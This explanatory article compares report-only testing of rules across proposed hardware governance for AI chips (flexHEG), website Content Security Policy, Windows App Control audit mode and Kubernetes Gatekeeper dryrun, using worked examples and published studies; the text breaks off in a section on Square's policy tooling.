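# Testing AI Chip Rules in Report-Only Mode Before They Bind

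## What does it mean to run a chip rule without enforcing it?

Report-only mode tests a rule on real activity before the rule is enforced. A computer system checks each action against the rule, logs those the rule would have blocked, and lets every action go ahead. Website operators test content rules this way, as do people who run fleets of Windows computers or Kubernetes clusters (groups of machines that share the work of running packaged software). Some researchers have proposed that AI chips should enforce rules on their own use, with signed updates to change the rules. A mistake in such a rule could stop lawful work on many chips, which raises the question of whether a new chip rule could also start in report-only mode.

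### Accelerators and the flexHEG proposal

An accelerator is a processor built for training and running AI models, such as a graphics processing unit (GPU). Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, report that Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use, and that Google, Amazon, AMD, Intel and Huawei offer rival designs. Training a large model on one chip would take too long, so developers split the work across thousands of chips, which exchange partial results over fast links. Meta trained the largest version of its Llama 3 model on 16,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, and the Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 chips for 56 days. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, give more than 100,000 H100s as an example of what the leading developers use.

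Jobs of this size often break down even without chip rules. Meta's run had 466 interruptions in 54 days, between eight and nine a day, and confirmed hardware problems caused 78% of the unexpected ones. The chips depend on each other's results, so trouble on a few tends to hold up the rest, and a rule that can stop a chip adds another way for the whole job to stop.

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is a proposal to put such rules on the hardware itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a report for the British research funding agency ARIA, proposes adding a guarantee processor to each accelerator or small group of accelerators. This auxiliary processor would sit between the accelerator and the rest of the world, with access to the data and instructions going in and out. It could sign statements about the work, such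 as that a model took less than a given amount of computation to train, without revealing how the model works.

A tamper-proof enclosure would surround both processors. If somebody tried to break in, the device would wipe its secret keys and, if an optional setting were on, also destroy the accelerator by blowing microscopic fuses. The designers keep this tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. A faulty rule might therefore idle a chip, but it should not be able to destroy one.

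The guarantee processor's firmware, its built-in software, could also carry a ruleset, which sets conditions on how the owner may use the accelerator. The chip's owner, a group of states, or somebody in between could have the power to change the ruleset. Petrie and Aarne describe a possible shared version, in which the guarantee processor holds a list of *n* authorised parties and accepts a new ruleset only if at least *k* of them have signed it with their cryptographic keys, so that no single party can impose a rule.

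One design choice in the proposal that matters a good deal for testing is what happens when an owner ignores updates. Petrie and colleagues suggest that the guarantee processor could require a firmware update at regular intervals, such as every three months, and block the chip if none arrives. The rule-makers could change the interval. In the more detailed version by Petrie and Aarne, the chip needs a periodic renewal message to keep running, and each message specifies the oldest ruleset version the chip may use. The message can travel by any channel, so the method also works for chips with no internet connection. With long intervals, an owner can put off a rule for months. Shortening them brings new rules in sooner but makes more work for operators.

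The other choice is whether the system can stop work at all. In a verification-only design, the devices produce trustworthy evidence about what the chips did and leave the response to governments or inspectors. In an enforcing design, the devices block whatever breaks the ruleset. Petrie and colleagues treat both as serious options, with many variants between them. Enforcement prevents violations directly, but it is harder to build, and they concede that it gives whoever sets the rules great power over the chips at very little cost.

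Unlike a verification-only device, which never has the power to block, a device in report-only mode has that power but does not use it for one new rule during a trial period. The other rules and the update deadline stay in force, so a chip that missed the update carrying the report-only rule could still halt.

This all remains a proposal. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) sorts 20 governance mechanisms by readiness and places both flexHEG's verifiable claims and hardware-enforced licensing in the class "requires R&D", which covers technically plausible ideas that lack working prototypes. That may be slightly harsh, as Petrie and Aarne mention an existing flexHEG prototype that uses high-resolution power measurements, but a device that measures power is still far from a ruleset in force across a fleet. Some of the pieces resemble existing commercial products. Intel,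 for example, already sells licences that unlock extra functions on its processors. Narrower measures, such as the location checks in the US Chip Security Act, require much less of the chip.

Petrie and Aarne estimate that if manufacturers built the full version of flexHEG into new accelerators, those chips would displace older ones in frontier AI development 3.7 to 7.9 years after the work began. Retrofitted parts or firmware changes could come sooner, but with weaker security or less access to what the chip is doing.

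### Why one faulty rule could stop so much

The features that would make a ruleset hard to evade would also make its mistakes hard to correct. Petrie and colleagues expect a ruleset to be generally the same for everyone, which prevents the rule-makers from singling out an enemy but also means that an error affects everyone. The update deadline forces owners to install faulty versions as well as good ones, and the enclosure prevents them from switching the rules off. Because a fix changes the ruleset, it also needs *k* signatures before any chip will accept it, which could take a while if the signatories are governments.

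The damage would spread faster or slower depending on when owners installed the update. If they installed it at different times, the first failures might serve as a warning to owners who had not yet updated. An operator that updated an entire data centre overnight would get no such warning, and all its affected jobs could stop together.

The proposal includes a partial safeguard called the baseline ruleset, a simple fallback that would always permit some kinds of work, such as jobs on small clusters, even when a licence or a full ruleset had expired. It would help a university laboratory with a few dozen chips but do little for a job on 10,000 chips. The proposal also warns that nobody could reliably fix a bug in the baseline, because chip owners could decline the correction.

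Petrie and Aarne's 25 design goals include one that false positives in guarantee checks should be rare, to avoid disruption. A false positive here is a block, or a log entry reporting a would-be block, caused by activity that the rule was meant to allow. They give no figure for "rare", and it would be hard to set one for a rule that has never been tried on real work. O'Gara and colleagues leave a similar question open for location checks, where a false positive could also disrupt an innocent operator.

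### The four steps of a rule

One example of a chip rule is *a job linking more than 5,000 chips needs a valid licence*. The number is invented, but researchers have proposed rules of this kind. Petrie and colleagues suggest that very large training runs could require a licence, granted by an authority after the developer passes an audit. The licence could have a time limit, so that the authority could in effect revoke it by declining to renew. O'Gara and colleagues describe a related cap on the number of chips that may link together, which an owner could raise only with permission from a trusted body such as a regulator.

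A licence in these schemes is a small digital file that the authority signs with a private key. The chip holds the matching public key in memory that the owner cannot alter, and uses it to detect forged licences. The file can also include a serial number, to prevent reuse, and the identity of the device it covers.

Enforcing the rule takes four steps:

1. **Observe.** The guarantee processor collects the relevant facts, here the number of chips in the job and the contents of the licence.
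2. **Evaluate.** It applies the rule to those facts and gets an answer: allowed or not allowed.
3. **Record.** It writes the answer to a log, with enough of the facts for somebody to check it afterwards.
4. **Act.** It lets the job run, or else refuses, halts or slows it.

A rule is binding when a violation leads to a refusal, a halt or a slowdown at the fourth step. Report-only mode keeps the first three steps and drops the fourth, so the job runs whatever the answer. If the answer was "not allowed", the log holds a would-block event, an entry marking a job that the rule would have stopped had it been binding.

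The third step, logging, is easy to overlook. O'Gara and colleagues don't include a log among the three core components of a chip licensing scheme, which are the licence, a meter that measures use, and a throttling action that shuts down or slows the chip when no valid licence is present. A binding rule can work imperfectly without a log because the operator of a blocked job will notice. Without the throttling action, the log is the rule's only output, so a chip would need a secure way to keep one.

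### One job in both modes

Suppose a developer starts a training job on 10,000 chips on 1 June, under a licence valid until 4 November. The licence gives its expiry date as 04/11. A new version of the rule has just reached the fleet, and its code reads dates with the month first, so it treats the licence as having expired on 11 April.

Petrie and Aarne sketch a procedure for linking chips that shows where such a check could go. The developer first declares which chips will send data to which, listing an identity number for each. Each guarantee processor finds its own partners in this declaration and generates a session key, a temporary key that the partners need to decrypt its data. It then sends the key to the partners approved for the job. In one version of the procedure, an outside authority gives the approval. In this example, the guarantee processor applies the licence rule itself before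 it sends the key.

The two modes are the same up to that point. Each guarantee processor counts 10,000 chips in the declaration, which is more than 5,000, and looks up the licence. It reads the expiry date as 11 April and determines that the job is not allowed. It then records the count, the licence number, the expiry date it read, and the result.

If the rule is binding, the guarantee processor now withholds its session key. So do the other 9,999, since they run the same code and read the same licence. No links form and the job never starts. The developer has done nothing wrong, but it can't fix the problem alone. It has to wait for the signatories to approve a corrected rule, or persuade the authority to issue a new licence that the faulty code will accept.

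In report-only mode the rule blocks nothing, so the keys go out, the links form and the job starts on time. The log records as many as 10,000 would-block events, all caused by one misread date. Anyone who compares an entry with the licence will see an April date in one and a November date in the other, and recognise a false positive. The rule's authors can then correct the code before anyone loses a day's work.

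However, catching the fault this way takes some luck. The faulty code would have read a licence valid until 7 September as valid until 9 July. On 1 June it would still have accepted that licence, and the log would have shown nothing wrong.

### Other ways to test a rule

Report-only mode resembles several other kinds of test, but each can find different problems. In a simulation, engineers run the rule against invented jobs on test machines. This is cheap and safe, and they can try situations that no customer has yet produced. But a simulation contains only the problems that somebody thought to put in. For example, if testers had written the dates on their sample licences with the month first, the faulty rule would have passed every time.

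Replay means running a new rule over logs of past activity. Petrie and Aarne propose something close to it for catching cheats, in which the software that classifies workloads is periodically updated and then used to recheck old usage logs for violations the earlier version missed. The same technique could find false positives without waiting for new jobs, but it can only use what the old logs contain. If they recorded the size of each job but not the licence file, replay can't show whether the new code misreads the date in the licence. A report-only rule reads the actual licence on the actual chip when a job is about to start.

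Engineers can also make a rule binding on a few chips before extending it to the rest. Unlike a report-only trial, this shows how operators cope with a real block, and it may work well for a rule about single chips. It works badly for the licence rule, which applies only to jobs linking more than 5,000 chips. If the few chips form a separate cluster of 500, no job confined to that cluster can be large enough to trigger the rule. If the 500 chips are instead scattered among larger clusters, each of them could hold up a job running on thousands of others.

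## What happened when websites tested content rules this way?

Website operators have tested Content Security Policy (CSP) rules in report-only mode for more than a decade. With CSP, an operator lists the sources that may supply scripts, images and other content to a page, and the visitor's browser blocks content from any other source. Servers send these rules to every visitor, so researchers can see which sites tested a rule, which later enforced it and which gave up. Browsers have widely supported CSP since 2012, but the standard is still changing. *Content Security Policy Level 3* (2026), from the web standards body W3C, is a working draft.

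CSP is mainly meant to stop cross-site scripting, an attack in which someone slips code into a page, for instance through a comment form, and other visitors' browsers run it as if it were the site's own. Under CSP, the browser checks where a script came from, because it can't tell good code from bad. CSP also blocks inline scripts, which are in the page and have no separate source to check, unless the operator adds an exception called `unsafe-inline`. Many operators add it because their sites depend on inline scripts, although it removes most of the protection.

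### One policy under two headers

Suppose the operator of an online shop writes this policy:

`script-src 'self' cdn.example; report-uri /csp-reports`

The policy allows scripts from the shop's own server and from `cdn.example`, and browsers should report any violation to `/csp-reports`. The operator has forgotten that the checkout page also loads a script from a payment company, `pay.example`.

The server sends the policy in a header, a labelled line of information that arrives ahead of the page. Under the label `Content-Security-Policy`, the browser enforces the policy, so the payment script doesn't load and the customer can't pay. Under the label `Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only`, the browser checks the same script against the same policy, finds the same violation, and loads the script anyway. It then sends the shop a report, which looks roughly like this without the protocol prefixes:

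```
"document-uri": "shop.example/checkout",
"blocked-uri": "pay.example",
"violated-directive": "script-src 'self' cdn.example",
"disposition": "report"
```

This is a would-block event. The last line shows that the browser let the script through, even though the second line has "blocked" in its name. The report includes the payment company's site but not the exact file. MDN's *Content Security Policy Report Only*, an older page from Mozilla's documentation for web developers, explains that browsers shorten addresses on other sites to avoid leaking sensitive information. The operator still has enough information to add `pay.example` to the list before any customer has trouble.

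Report-only mode is useful to a site's operator only if the policy includes an address for the reports. Without one, the header has no effect, according to MDN's current page, *Content-Security-Policy-Report-Only header*. The browser does still record violations in its developer console, but that is on the visitor's computer, where the operator will never see them. Calzavara, Rabitti and Bugliesi (2016), in *Content Security Problems?*, checked the home pages of the million most popular sites and found 94 that had a report-only policy but no address for the reports.

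An operator can also send both headers at once, enforcing a loose policy while testing a stricter one. The standard encourages this, but only 103 of the 8,133 sites with CSP in that crawl did it. Helme, who runs a service that collects CSP reports, describes a case where it helped in *Safari doesn't like CSP*. He wanted to shorten his own policy by dropping the `https` prefix before each source, and made the change in the report-only version first. Safari sent many reports because it misread the shorter form, which was correct and worked in Chrome and Firefox. A chip rule could have the same problem if accelerators from different makers interpreted it differently.

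Report-only mode can't test every part of a policy. The `sandbox` directive cuts a page off from the rest of its site and can disable forms and scripts, and browsers are supposed to ignore it in a report-only header. Safari enforced it anyway, and Helme says Microsoft's Edge did too. He had left out a setting his test site needed, so a policy that should have blocked nothing broke the site. The policy also produced no violation report, because the browser blocked the site's requests under a different security rule. It is therefore worth checking that report-only mode blocks nothing before relying on it.

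### Ten million reports from four sites

The operator in the shop example already has a nearly complete list. In *Why Is CSP Failing?*, Weissbacher, Lauinger and Robertson (2014) tried to build one from scratch on four of their own sites. Their report-only policy allowed no content, so everything a page loaded would produce a report. They added each reported source to a list of allowed sources, which in theory should have ended up containing everything the sites needed and nothing else.

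They collected more than 10 million reports and kept about 7.2 million after removing duplicates and some errors caused by a browser bug. They then checked every entry by hand.

| Site | Reports kept | Entries on the resulting list | Entries that belonged there |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, personal page | 1,100 | 14 | 3 |
| B, personal page | 21,800 | 221 | 14 |
| C, institutional page | 48,000 | 226 | 38 |
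| D, analysis service | 7.1 million | 1,113 | 22 |

Most entries were for content that the sites had never included. Site A had no scripts, yet its list allowed scripts from five outside hosts. Browser extensions caused much of this noise. Ad blockers, price-comparison toolbars, a virus scanner and other add-ons insert their own scripts or images into a page, and the browser reports them as if they were part of the site. A mobile internet provider also seems to have inserted an image into a page on its way to the visitor. Some extensions leave a recognisable label in the report, but filtering by those labels removed fewer than 5% of the wrong entries.

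Keeping the most often reported sources and dropping the rare ones didn't solve the problem either. Only about 4% of reports on site D led to a wrong entry, but one price-comparison script appeared more than 22,000 times, while a progress meter that the site actually used appeared only 9,000 times. An attacker could also distort the counts by sending forged reports.

Waiting longer helped somewhat. On site B, nearly all the valid entries appeared within two days, but the last one, for an embedded YouTube video, took about two weeks. Wrong entries kept arriving at a steady rate, so every extra week meant more checking. Operators would need to know their sites fairly well to judge when they had waited long enough.

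The reports also missed part of site B. Weissbacher and colleagues ran a crawler, a program that follows links from page to page, and found nine entries that no visitor's browser had reported. A technical mistake had kept the CSP header off a small portion of the site. An empty log can therefore mean either that a rule would block nothing or that it never ran.

After the hand-checking, the policies were more or less usable, though site B's would also have needed the crawler's nine entries. But people who knew the sites had to review more than 1,500 entries, and Weissbacher and colleagues describe the work as tedious and error-prone.

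An operator who skipped the review could easily write a rule that allowed the noise too. Something like this may have happened at DNB, a Norwegian financial company. Its site was the only one of the 10,000 most popular that Weissbacher and colleagues saw move from report-only mode to enforcement. After collecting reports for eight months, DNB enforced a policy that allowed inline scripts and listed 74 default sources, including labels that belong to browser extensions. The researchers thought this policy offered little more protection than having none.

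### What became of 449 trials

Roth, Barron and colleagues (2020), in *Complex Security Policy?*, followed a much larger group of sites, 10,000 popular ones, from 2012 to 2018. They collected the headers that the Internet Archive stores with its dated copies of web pages, and found that 449 of the sites had at some point used report-only mode to test a policy restricting content.

Of the 449 websites, 130 (29%) later enforced a content policy. Another 86 enforced only simpler parts of CSP, such as directives that make browsers load everything over encrypted connections or control which other sites may embed the page. The remaining 233 never enforced any policy. The paper's introduction and discussion give 251 for this last group, but the body gives 233, which brings the three groups to 449.

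The 29% may understate how often serious trials lead to enforcement. The records stop at the end of 2018, so a site that began testing that autumn and enforced its policy the next spring counts as one that never did. Some of the 449 sites may also not have been running a real trial. In 2016, Calzavara and colleagues found 5,016 sites with a report-only policy, and 3,432 of them had the same one, which the online-shop software Shopify supplied by default. They suspected that many developers didn't know it was there, and a trial can't lead to a decision if nobody reads the reports. Such sites are probably rarer among the long-established ones that Roth and colleagues studied.

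However, a site could enforce a content policy that wasn't strict. In December 2018, about 90% of the content policies in force across the 10,000 sites still allowed inline scripts. Only 40 sites had a strict policy in force by then, with or without a trial first.

### Airbnb's three years of testing

Airbnb sent its first report-only Content Security Policy (CSP) header on 12 November 2014, with a list of 17 sites that could supply scripts. By 27 March 2015 the list had grown to 21. The next day, still in report-only mode, the company switched to a policy that accepted scripts from any site with an encrypted connection, though an attacker can easily set up such a site. It enforced a revised version on 1 May, turned CSP off on 9 May, and brought it back on 22 May.

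For the next two and a half years, Airbnb enforced a policy that gave almost no protection against injected scripts, because it still allowed scripts from any encrypted site. Even so, the company had to change the policy 222 times, each time to add or remove hashes, the digital fingerprints a browser uses to identify approved inline scripts.

On 8 December 2017, Airbnb began testing a limited list again. It enforced one five weeks later, on 13 January 2018, but went back to trusting every encrypted site after three days. The archived headers don't show why, but such a quick reversal suggests that enforcement broke something that the reports hadn't revealed or that nobody had acted on. After another 29 changes to its report-only policies, Airbnb enforced a limited list on 13 March 2018, which was still in force when the study ended. Reaching that point had taken three years and four months.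 Airbnb kept running a different policy in report-only mode alongside it and updating its hashes almost daily.

### Did the trials fail?

The 29% can be read as a poor success rate, since these operators set out to test a rule that would protect their visitors and most ended up without one. Some operators' own accounts fit this reading. In 2019, Roth and colleagues wrote to 2,699 sites about a related security setting and got replies from 117. In 24 of the replies, operators said they had tried to restrict content with CSP but had postponed the work or given up because it was too complex. In a follow-up survey, 31 people said they had already known about CSP. Of those, 23 said their site wouldn't work straight away under a reasonably secure policy, and two said it would. These groups were small and self-selected, but their members had run websites.

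A trial can also be useful when it ends without a rule. Roth and colleagues call this failing gracefully, because the operator learns that the policy would break the site and drops it before any visitor notices. The shopping site AliExpress began testing in September 2015 and eventually allowed inline scripts and up to 35 sources. In June 2016 it loosened the report-only policy to accept content from anywhere, and later it enforced only the directive for encrypted connections. ResearchGate, a network for scientists, went through 29 versions of an enforced policy first, so any breakage they caused affected real users. It moved to report-only mode in September 2018 and abandoned CSP in November.

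The headers show when a policy disappeared, but not whether the operator had found a conflict in the reports or had just lost interest. Most of the 86 sites that enforced only the simpler parts of CSP seem to have used the reports to keep what worked and drop what didn't, since 79 of them had tested those parts in report-only mode too. It is much harder to tell what happened at the 233 sites that enforced nothing. None of these sites had a deadline for deciding, so a trial could continue until somebody removed the header.

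Strict policies that lasted often did so because the operator had changed the site to suit the rule. The software-hosting company GitHub moved its scripts to an address of its own, until its list of allowed script sources needed only that one entry. The operator of a group of 16 adult websites removed the inline code from one site, got the policy working there, and then extended it to the others at intervals of a week or two.

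The 29% figure is a weak guide to how many chip rules would survive a trial. A website operator writes the rule, suffers if it goes wrong, and can drop it without asking anybody. In most flexHEG designs, people other than the chips' owners would set the rule. They might make it binding despite a bad trial, and the owners would have less reason to rearrange their work to make the rule succeed.

### Binding rules that went out of date

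Even a careful trial covers only the activity that occurs while it runs. Calzavara and colleagues repeated their crawl weekly for 14 weeks in 2016 and saw 26 sites move from report-only mode to enforcement and six go the other way. On 241 sites, enforced policies blocked the same content at every visit, with 322 such violations in all. The operators probably didn't know, since 190 of those sites gave browsers no address to send reports to.

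Other violations were temporary. Of the 682 that disappeared during the study, operators fixed only 95 by loosening the policy. The other 587 stopped for unrelated reasons, probably because the pages changed or showed different advertisements. A trial in the wrong week could have missed them. Two thirds of the sites that enforced CSP throughout the 14 weeks never changed their policies.

Airbnb could revise its policy 222 times because it needed nobody's permission. A chip rule that relied on a list of approved software could go out of date just as fast, and each correction would have to wait for *k* signatures. A rule about the number of linked chips should need fewer corrections. Website operators also found simple rules easier to manage. Roth and colleagues attribute much of CSP's growth after 2015 to the directives for encrypted connections and framing, which need little upkeep.

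CSP has become common since then, while report-only policies remain rare. Helme's *Top 1 Million Analysis June 2026* (2026) found an enforced policy on 170,057 of the 819,002 sites that responded (21%) and a report-only policy on 9,979 (1.2%). In August 2015, he had counted 1,365 sites with an enforced policy and 211 with a report-only policy. HTTP Archive's *Security*, part of its 2025 report on the state of the web, puts CSP use at 21.9%, up from 18.5% a year earlier. Neither survey shows how many of the enforced policies began as trials, because operators normally remove the report-only header when a trial ends.

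Many of these policies are still weak. HTTP Archive found `unsafe-inline` on 92% of the sites that restrict scripts, although browsers ignore it in some policies that also use newer safeguards. Reporting has become less common. Only 4.8% of the policies in Helme's crawl include an address for reports, compared with 21.6% of the enforcing sites that Calzavara and colleagues examined ten years earlier. Helme has an interest in pointing this out because he sells a reporting service, but the gap is large. Without reports, an operator may not learn that an old rule has started blocking something new, because a visitor who finds a button missing may leave without saying anything.

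## How do operators of computer fleets test access rules before enforcing them?

A company that runs its own fleet of computers owns the machines, the rules and the logs. This puts it in a better position to run a trial than a website operator, who depends on visitors' browsers to check a content rule and report the result. App Control for Business, which controls what code may run on Windows computers, has a report-only mode that Microsoft calls audit mode. Gatekeeper, which controls what users may run on a Kubernetes cluster, also has a report-only mode, set with `dryrun`.

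### One unlisted program on a Windows fleet

App Control for Business, formerly Windows Defender Application Control, works from a policy that lists the software an organisation trusts. When a file is about to run, Windows looks first for a rule that forbids it and then for one that allows it, according to Microsoft's *App Control Admin Tips & Known Issues*. If there is neither, the policy can still allow the file because an approved installer put it there or because Microsoft's cloud service rates it as safe. Windows blocks everything else.

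Suppose a hospital's IT team writes an App Control policy but forgets to allow the program that nurses use to print labels for blood samples. The team sends the policy to the hospital's computers in audit mode, which is option 3 in the policy file. When a nurse opens the label program, Windows runs it even though the policy doesn't allow it, and logs event 3076 on the computer. According to Microsoft, this is the main event App Control uses to record a file that would have been blocked. A linked entry, event 3089, describes the file's digital signature, which identifies the publisher.

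The team can draft rules from the log. Microsoft's *Use audit events to create App Control policy rules* explains how the `New-CIPolicy` command reads the events and writes a rule for each file. The team checks the draft, removes any rules it doesn't want, and merges the rest into the main policy. It sends out the new version, still in audit mode, and the label program stops producing events.

To make the policy binding, the team deletes option 3. If nobody had read the log, the label program would now fail to open for the nurse, and the computer would record event 3077, which means Windows blocked the file.

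The team can keep the audit policy at this point. Microsoft's *Enforce App Control for Business policies* suggests giving the binding version its own ID, so that both can run side by side while the team tests stricter rules. But on some older versions of Windows, a computer with more than 32 active policies crashes at startup, and Microsoft makes no exception for policies in audit mode.

### From audit to enforcement in stages

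Microsoft says every change to a policy should go through audit mode first. It advises organisations to divide their devices into deployment rings, which receive the policy one after another, and to set success criteria for each ring in advance. Administrators collect the audit events, adjust the rules and repeat until the remaining events match their expectations. They then enforce the policy in stages too. Microsoft recommends repeating the whole cycle whenever the organisation changes its software or what it trusts.

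Enforcement can begin with events still in the log, because some of them are correct. If someone at the hospital runs a game that the policy is meant to exclude, the log should record event 3076. Somebody therefore has to judge whether each event is a mistake. The guidance sets no minimum length for the trial and no maximum number of unexpected events, so a hurried team could follow it and still learn very little.

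For the first ring of computers under a binding policy, Microsoft strongly recommends two safety options. One lets a person at the keyboard turn enforcement off until the next restart. The other returns the policy to audit mode if it blocks a driver that Windows needs to start. Once the first ring has run without problems, the team can remove both.

Even then, Microsoft expects some users to find that a program they need no longer works. It advises organisations to train their helpdesk, tell users how to request an exception, and agree beforehand on the criteria for granting one.

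### When the log becomes the rule

Drafting rules from the log saves work but can defeat the purpose of the policy. `New-CIPolicy` treats every logged file the same way. If an attacker ran a password-stealing program on one of the hospital's computers during the trial, the draft could include a rule allowing it. If the team merged the draft without reading it, the binding policy would then let the program run on every computer in the fleet. DNB's website policy may have grown in much the same way.

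A drafted rule can also allow more than the program that prompted it. Microsoft's *Understand Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC) policy rules and file rules* describes several levels of rule, from a single file to everything a company publishes. For version 2.1 of the label program, the same event could produce any of these:

| Rule level | What the rule would allow |
|---|---|
| Hash | That exact file, until its next update |
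| FilePublisher | Files with that name from that publisher, version 2.1 or later |
| SignedVersion | Anything from that publisher, version 2.1 or later |
| Publisher | Anything from that publisher |

A hash rule is the safest, but the team would have to revise it whenever the program changed. A publisher rule keeps working after updates, but if the same company also sells a remote-control tool, anyone in the hospital could run that too, even though it never appeared in the log. Rules that allow any file in a given folder can be looser still. Microsoft gives the example of a wildcard pattern that matches a file in a Windows cache folder but also one in a folder named "Malware" in a user's downloads.

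The draft can leave out necessary programs as well. `New-CIPolicy` writes rules only for files still on the disk. If an installer unpacks a helper program, runs it and deletes it, the draft will have no rule for that program even though the log recorded the event, and the installation may fail once the policy is enforced. An administrator can add the missing rule by hand from the details in the log.

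Microsoft describes a more careful approach for a department that runs many servers. An administrator installs all the software the department is known to need on one reference server and builds the policy from that server. The administrator then needs the audit log only to find software they left out.

Whichever way the team starts, the log will mostly help it find rules that are too strict. By default, App Control records nothing when it allows a program, so a rule that allows too many programs produces no log entries.

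### Where audit mode and enforcement differ

Audit mode is not supposed to interfere with programs, but Microsoft's list of policy options warns of two exceptions. The first is option 19, dynamic code security, which applies the policy to code that programs built on Microsoft's .NET platform load from a network or generate as they run. The list says this option is always enforced, but Microsoft has since added an audit mode for it on Windows 11 24H2, Windows Server 2025 and later versions. On older versions, a policy with option 19 enforces it even when the rest of the policy is in audit mode, and a block usually stops or crashes the program. In a fleet with a mixture of versions, the same policy file could therefore be a harmless trial on some computers and break programs on others.

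The other exception concerns scripts, which App Control checks unless the administrator sets option 11. Windows relies on each script host, the program that runs the script, to apply the policy, and some hosts are stricter than the policy requires. According to Microsoft's *Script enforcement with Windows Defender Application Control (WDAC)*, Windows blocks all code in two older components, MSHTA and MSXML, under any active policy with script checks, even one in audit mode. An audit policy can also restrict PowerShell, the command tool that administrators use, if another policy on the same computer is already binding. Administrators can plan for these effects because Microsoft documents them, unlike Helme's trouble with Safari, which arose because the browser departed from the standard.

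A more serious problem for a trial is a check that runs only after the policy becomes binding. Many Windows programs share components called COM objects, each of which has a registered identity number. Under a binding policy, but not in audit mode, .NET compares that number with one calculated from the component's code and doesn't load the component if they differ. The hospital could run a year-long trial with no unexpected events and still have a program fail on the first day of enforcement. Windows doesn't log the failure, and the user would see only a general error message.

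Both modes miss some code. Many third-party Python and Java engines run scripts without checking them against the App Control policy. If the policy allows such an engine, all of the engine's scripts can run, and the log won't list them.

An administrator who simply counted the entries that do appear would overstate the damage. When .NET tries to run newly generated code, it can use two methods, and a block on either one produces event 3114. A single event is harmless because the second attempt worked, but two events for the same code within milliseconds mean a real problem.

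Audit mode can also slow a computer more than enforcement would. Windows normally keeps a record of which files have passed an enforced policy so that it doesn't have to recheck them, but it doesn't do this for policies in audit mode. A team that measured the slowdown during the trial might therefore overestimate the slowdown under enforcement.

### A driver rule that turns itself on

In April 2026, Microsoft began testing a new policy for drivers, the software that connects Windows to hardware such as printers and graphics cards. The trial runs on customers' computers and can lead to enforcement without anyone reading a log. Windows had continued to trust drivers from an old signing programme that gave no assurance about their security. The new policy blocks these drivers unless they are on a list of reputable ones, which Microsoft compiled using two years of data on which drivers people's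 computers load.

Microsoft's *The Windows Driver Policy* describes how each computer runs its own trial, starting in audit mode and counting its hours of use and restarts. If the computer loads a driver that the policy would block, both counts go back to zero. Once it reaches the required totals, it starts blocking such drivers. *Advancing Windows driver security* (Waxman, 2026) gives the totals at launch as 100 hours and three restarts (two on Windows Server). Both are required because some drivers load at startup and others only later. In June, Waxman added a note that Microsoft was raising the requirement to 250 hours.

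An office computer used 40 hours a week takes about six weeks to reach 250 hours, while a server that runs continuously takes less than 11 days. Waxman writes that the trial protects computers that use an old driver legitimately but infrequently, though this is true only if they use it often enough to keep resetting the counts. A laboratory that connects an old instrument once a quarter could find that Windows now blocks its driver, and Microsoft's support page has an entry for people whose driver used to work and has suddenly stopped. A computer that loads an old driver every week may never leave audit mode, so its owner avoids disruption but gets no protection.

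The automatic trial ensures that a decision follows from the evidence, which often didn't happen at the 233 websites that tested a policy and enforced nothing. It also bases the decision on how each computer is used. But it can't account for how important a driver is. Most owners can't make an exception for one driver and would have to turn off the whole policy by hand. Waxman describes a way for organisations to permit their own drivers, but only if they control the keys that their computers trust at startup.

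### One Kubernetes rule in three modes

Kubernetes schedules work on shared clusters, including many that train or run AI models. A user might ask it to start a pod, a group of one or more packaged programs that run together on one machine. An admission controller checks such requests before the cluster carries them out. Kubernetes' *Admission Webhook Good Practices* explains that the controller intercepts requests to create, update or delete something and can pass them to a webhook, a separate service that approves, rejects or changes them.

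Gatekeeper is a webhook built on Open Policy Agent, a general tool for writing and checking rules. Each Gatekeeper rule has a setting called `enforcementAction`, which can be `dryrun`, `warn` or `deny`. The default is `deny`, so a rule is binding if the operator forgets the setting. App Control policies, by contrast, start in audit mode by default.

Open Policy Agent's *Handling Constraint Violations* gives an example of a rule that restricts pods to software from a source called `openpolicyagent`. If a user requests a pod containing nginx, a common web server, from another source, the pod still starts as usual under `dryrun` and the user notices nothing. The violation appears in the rule's status, a list that administrators can read.

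Changing the setting to `warn` still lets the pod start, but the user immediately sees this message:

`container <nginx> has an invalid image repo <nginx>, allowed repos are ["openpolicyagent"]`

Under `deny`, the cluster refuses the request and there is no pod.

The warning is useful because it reaches the person who knows what the pod is for. That person can switch to an approved copy of the web server, or object to the rule, before the rule blocks anything. An administrator reading the status list may have to ask around to find out whether the web server is legitimate. However, if an automatic system sent the request, the warning may end up in output that nobody reads.

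### Checking what is already running

Checking new requests misses pods that started before the rule existed, so Gatekeeper also periodically audits everything already on the cluster against the rules. Google Cloud's *Auditing using constraints* gives an example in which an administrator creates a rule in `dryrun` that requires pods to run under user number 3333. Less than five minutes later, the audit has found five pods that break it.

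All five are part of the cluster's own machinery. Three are copies of `kube-proxy`, which directs network traffic, one helps to manage the cluster's configuration, and the last is Gatekeeper itself. Gatekeeper checks requests and doesn't shut down pods that are already running, so these five would have kept running under a binding rule. But the rule could have blocked a replacement when one of them crashed or moved to another machine. Without the audit, the administrator might have made the rule binding after a quiet week and discovered the problem much later, during a repair.

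The audit only records what is on the cluster when it runs, so it will miss a pod that somebody creates and deletes between two audits. An operator can catch such violations with the `--log-denies` setting, which logs every violation as the request arrives, whether the rule is in `dryrun`, `warn` or `deny`. The setting is also useful after the trial because, according to Google Cloud, refused requests don't appear in the audit logs. An operator who relied on those logs might see violations fall to almost nothing after enforcement and conclude that users had adapted, when the cluster was refusing their requests.

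Gatekeeper can also apply one rule differently at different places, as Open Policy Agent's *Enforcement points in Gatekeeper* describes. Developers can check their files with a command-line tool, `gator`, before they send them to the cluster. For a new rule, the operator can set `gator` to deny and the cluster to warn. A faulty rule then causes a failed test on a developer's computer, but the cluster keeps accepting work. If a rule looks up outside data and takes a long time, the operator can run it only in the audit, so that no request has to wait.

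Once the operator sets actions for particular places, however, the audit applies the rule only if the operator lists the audit too. An operator could easily add a warning for new requests and accidentally stop checking existing pods.

### How Square moves a rule towards enforcement

The payments company Square needed to replace an older Kubernetes security feature without disrupting the teams that used its clusters. Square's *Kube-Policies* describes how the company decided that Gatekeeper and two other tools didn't meet its requirements at the time, and then built its own admission controller on Open Policy Agent.

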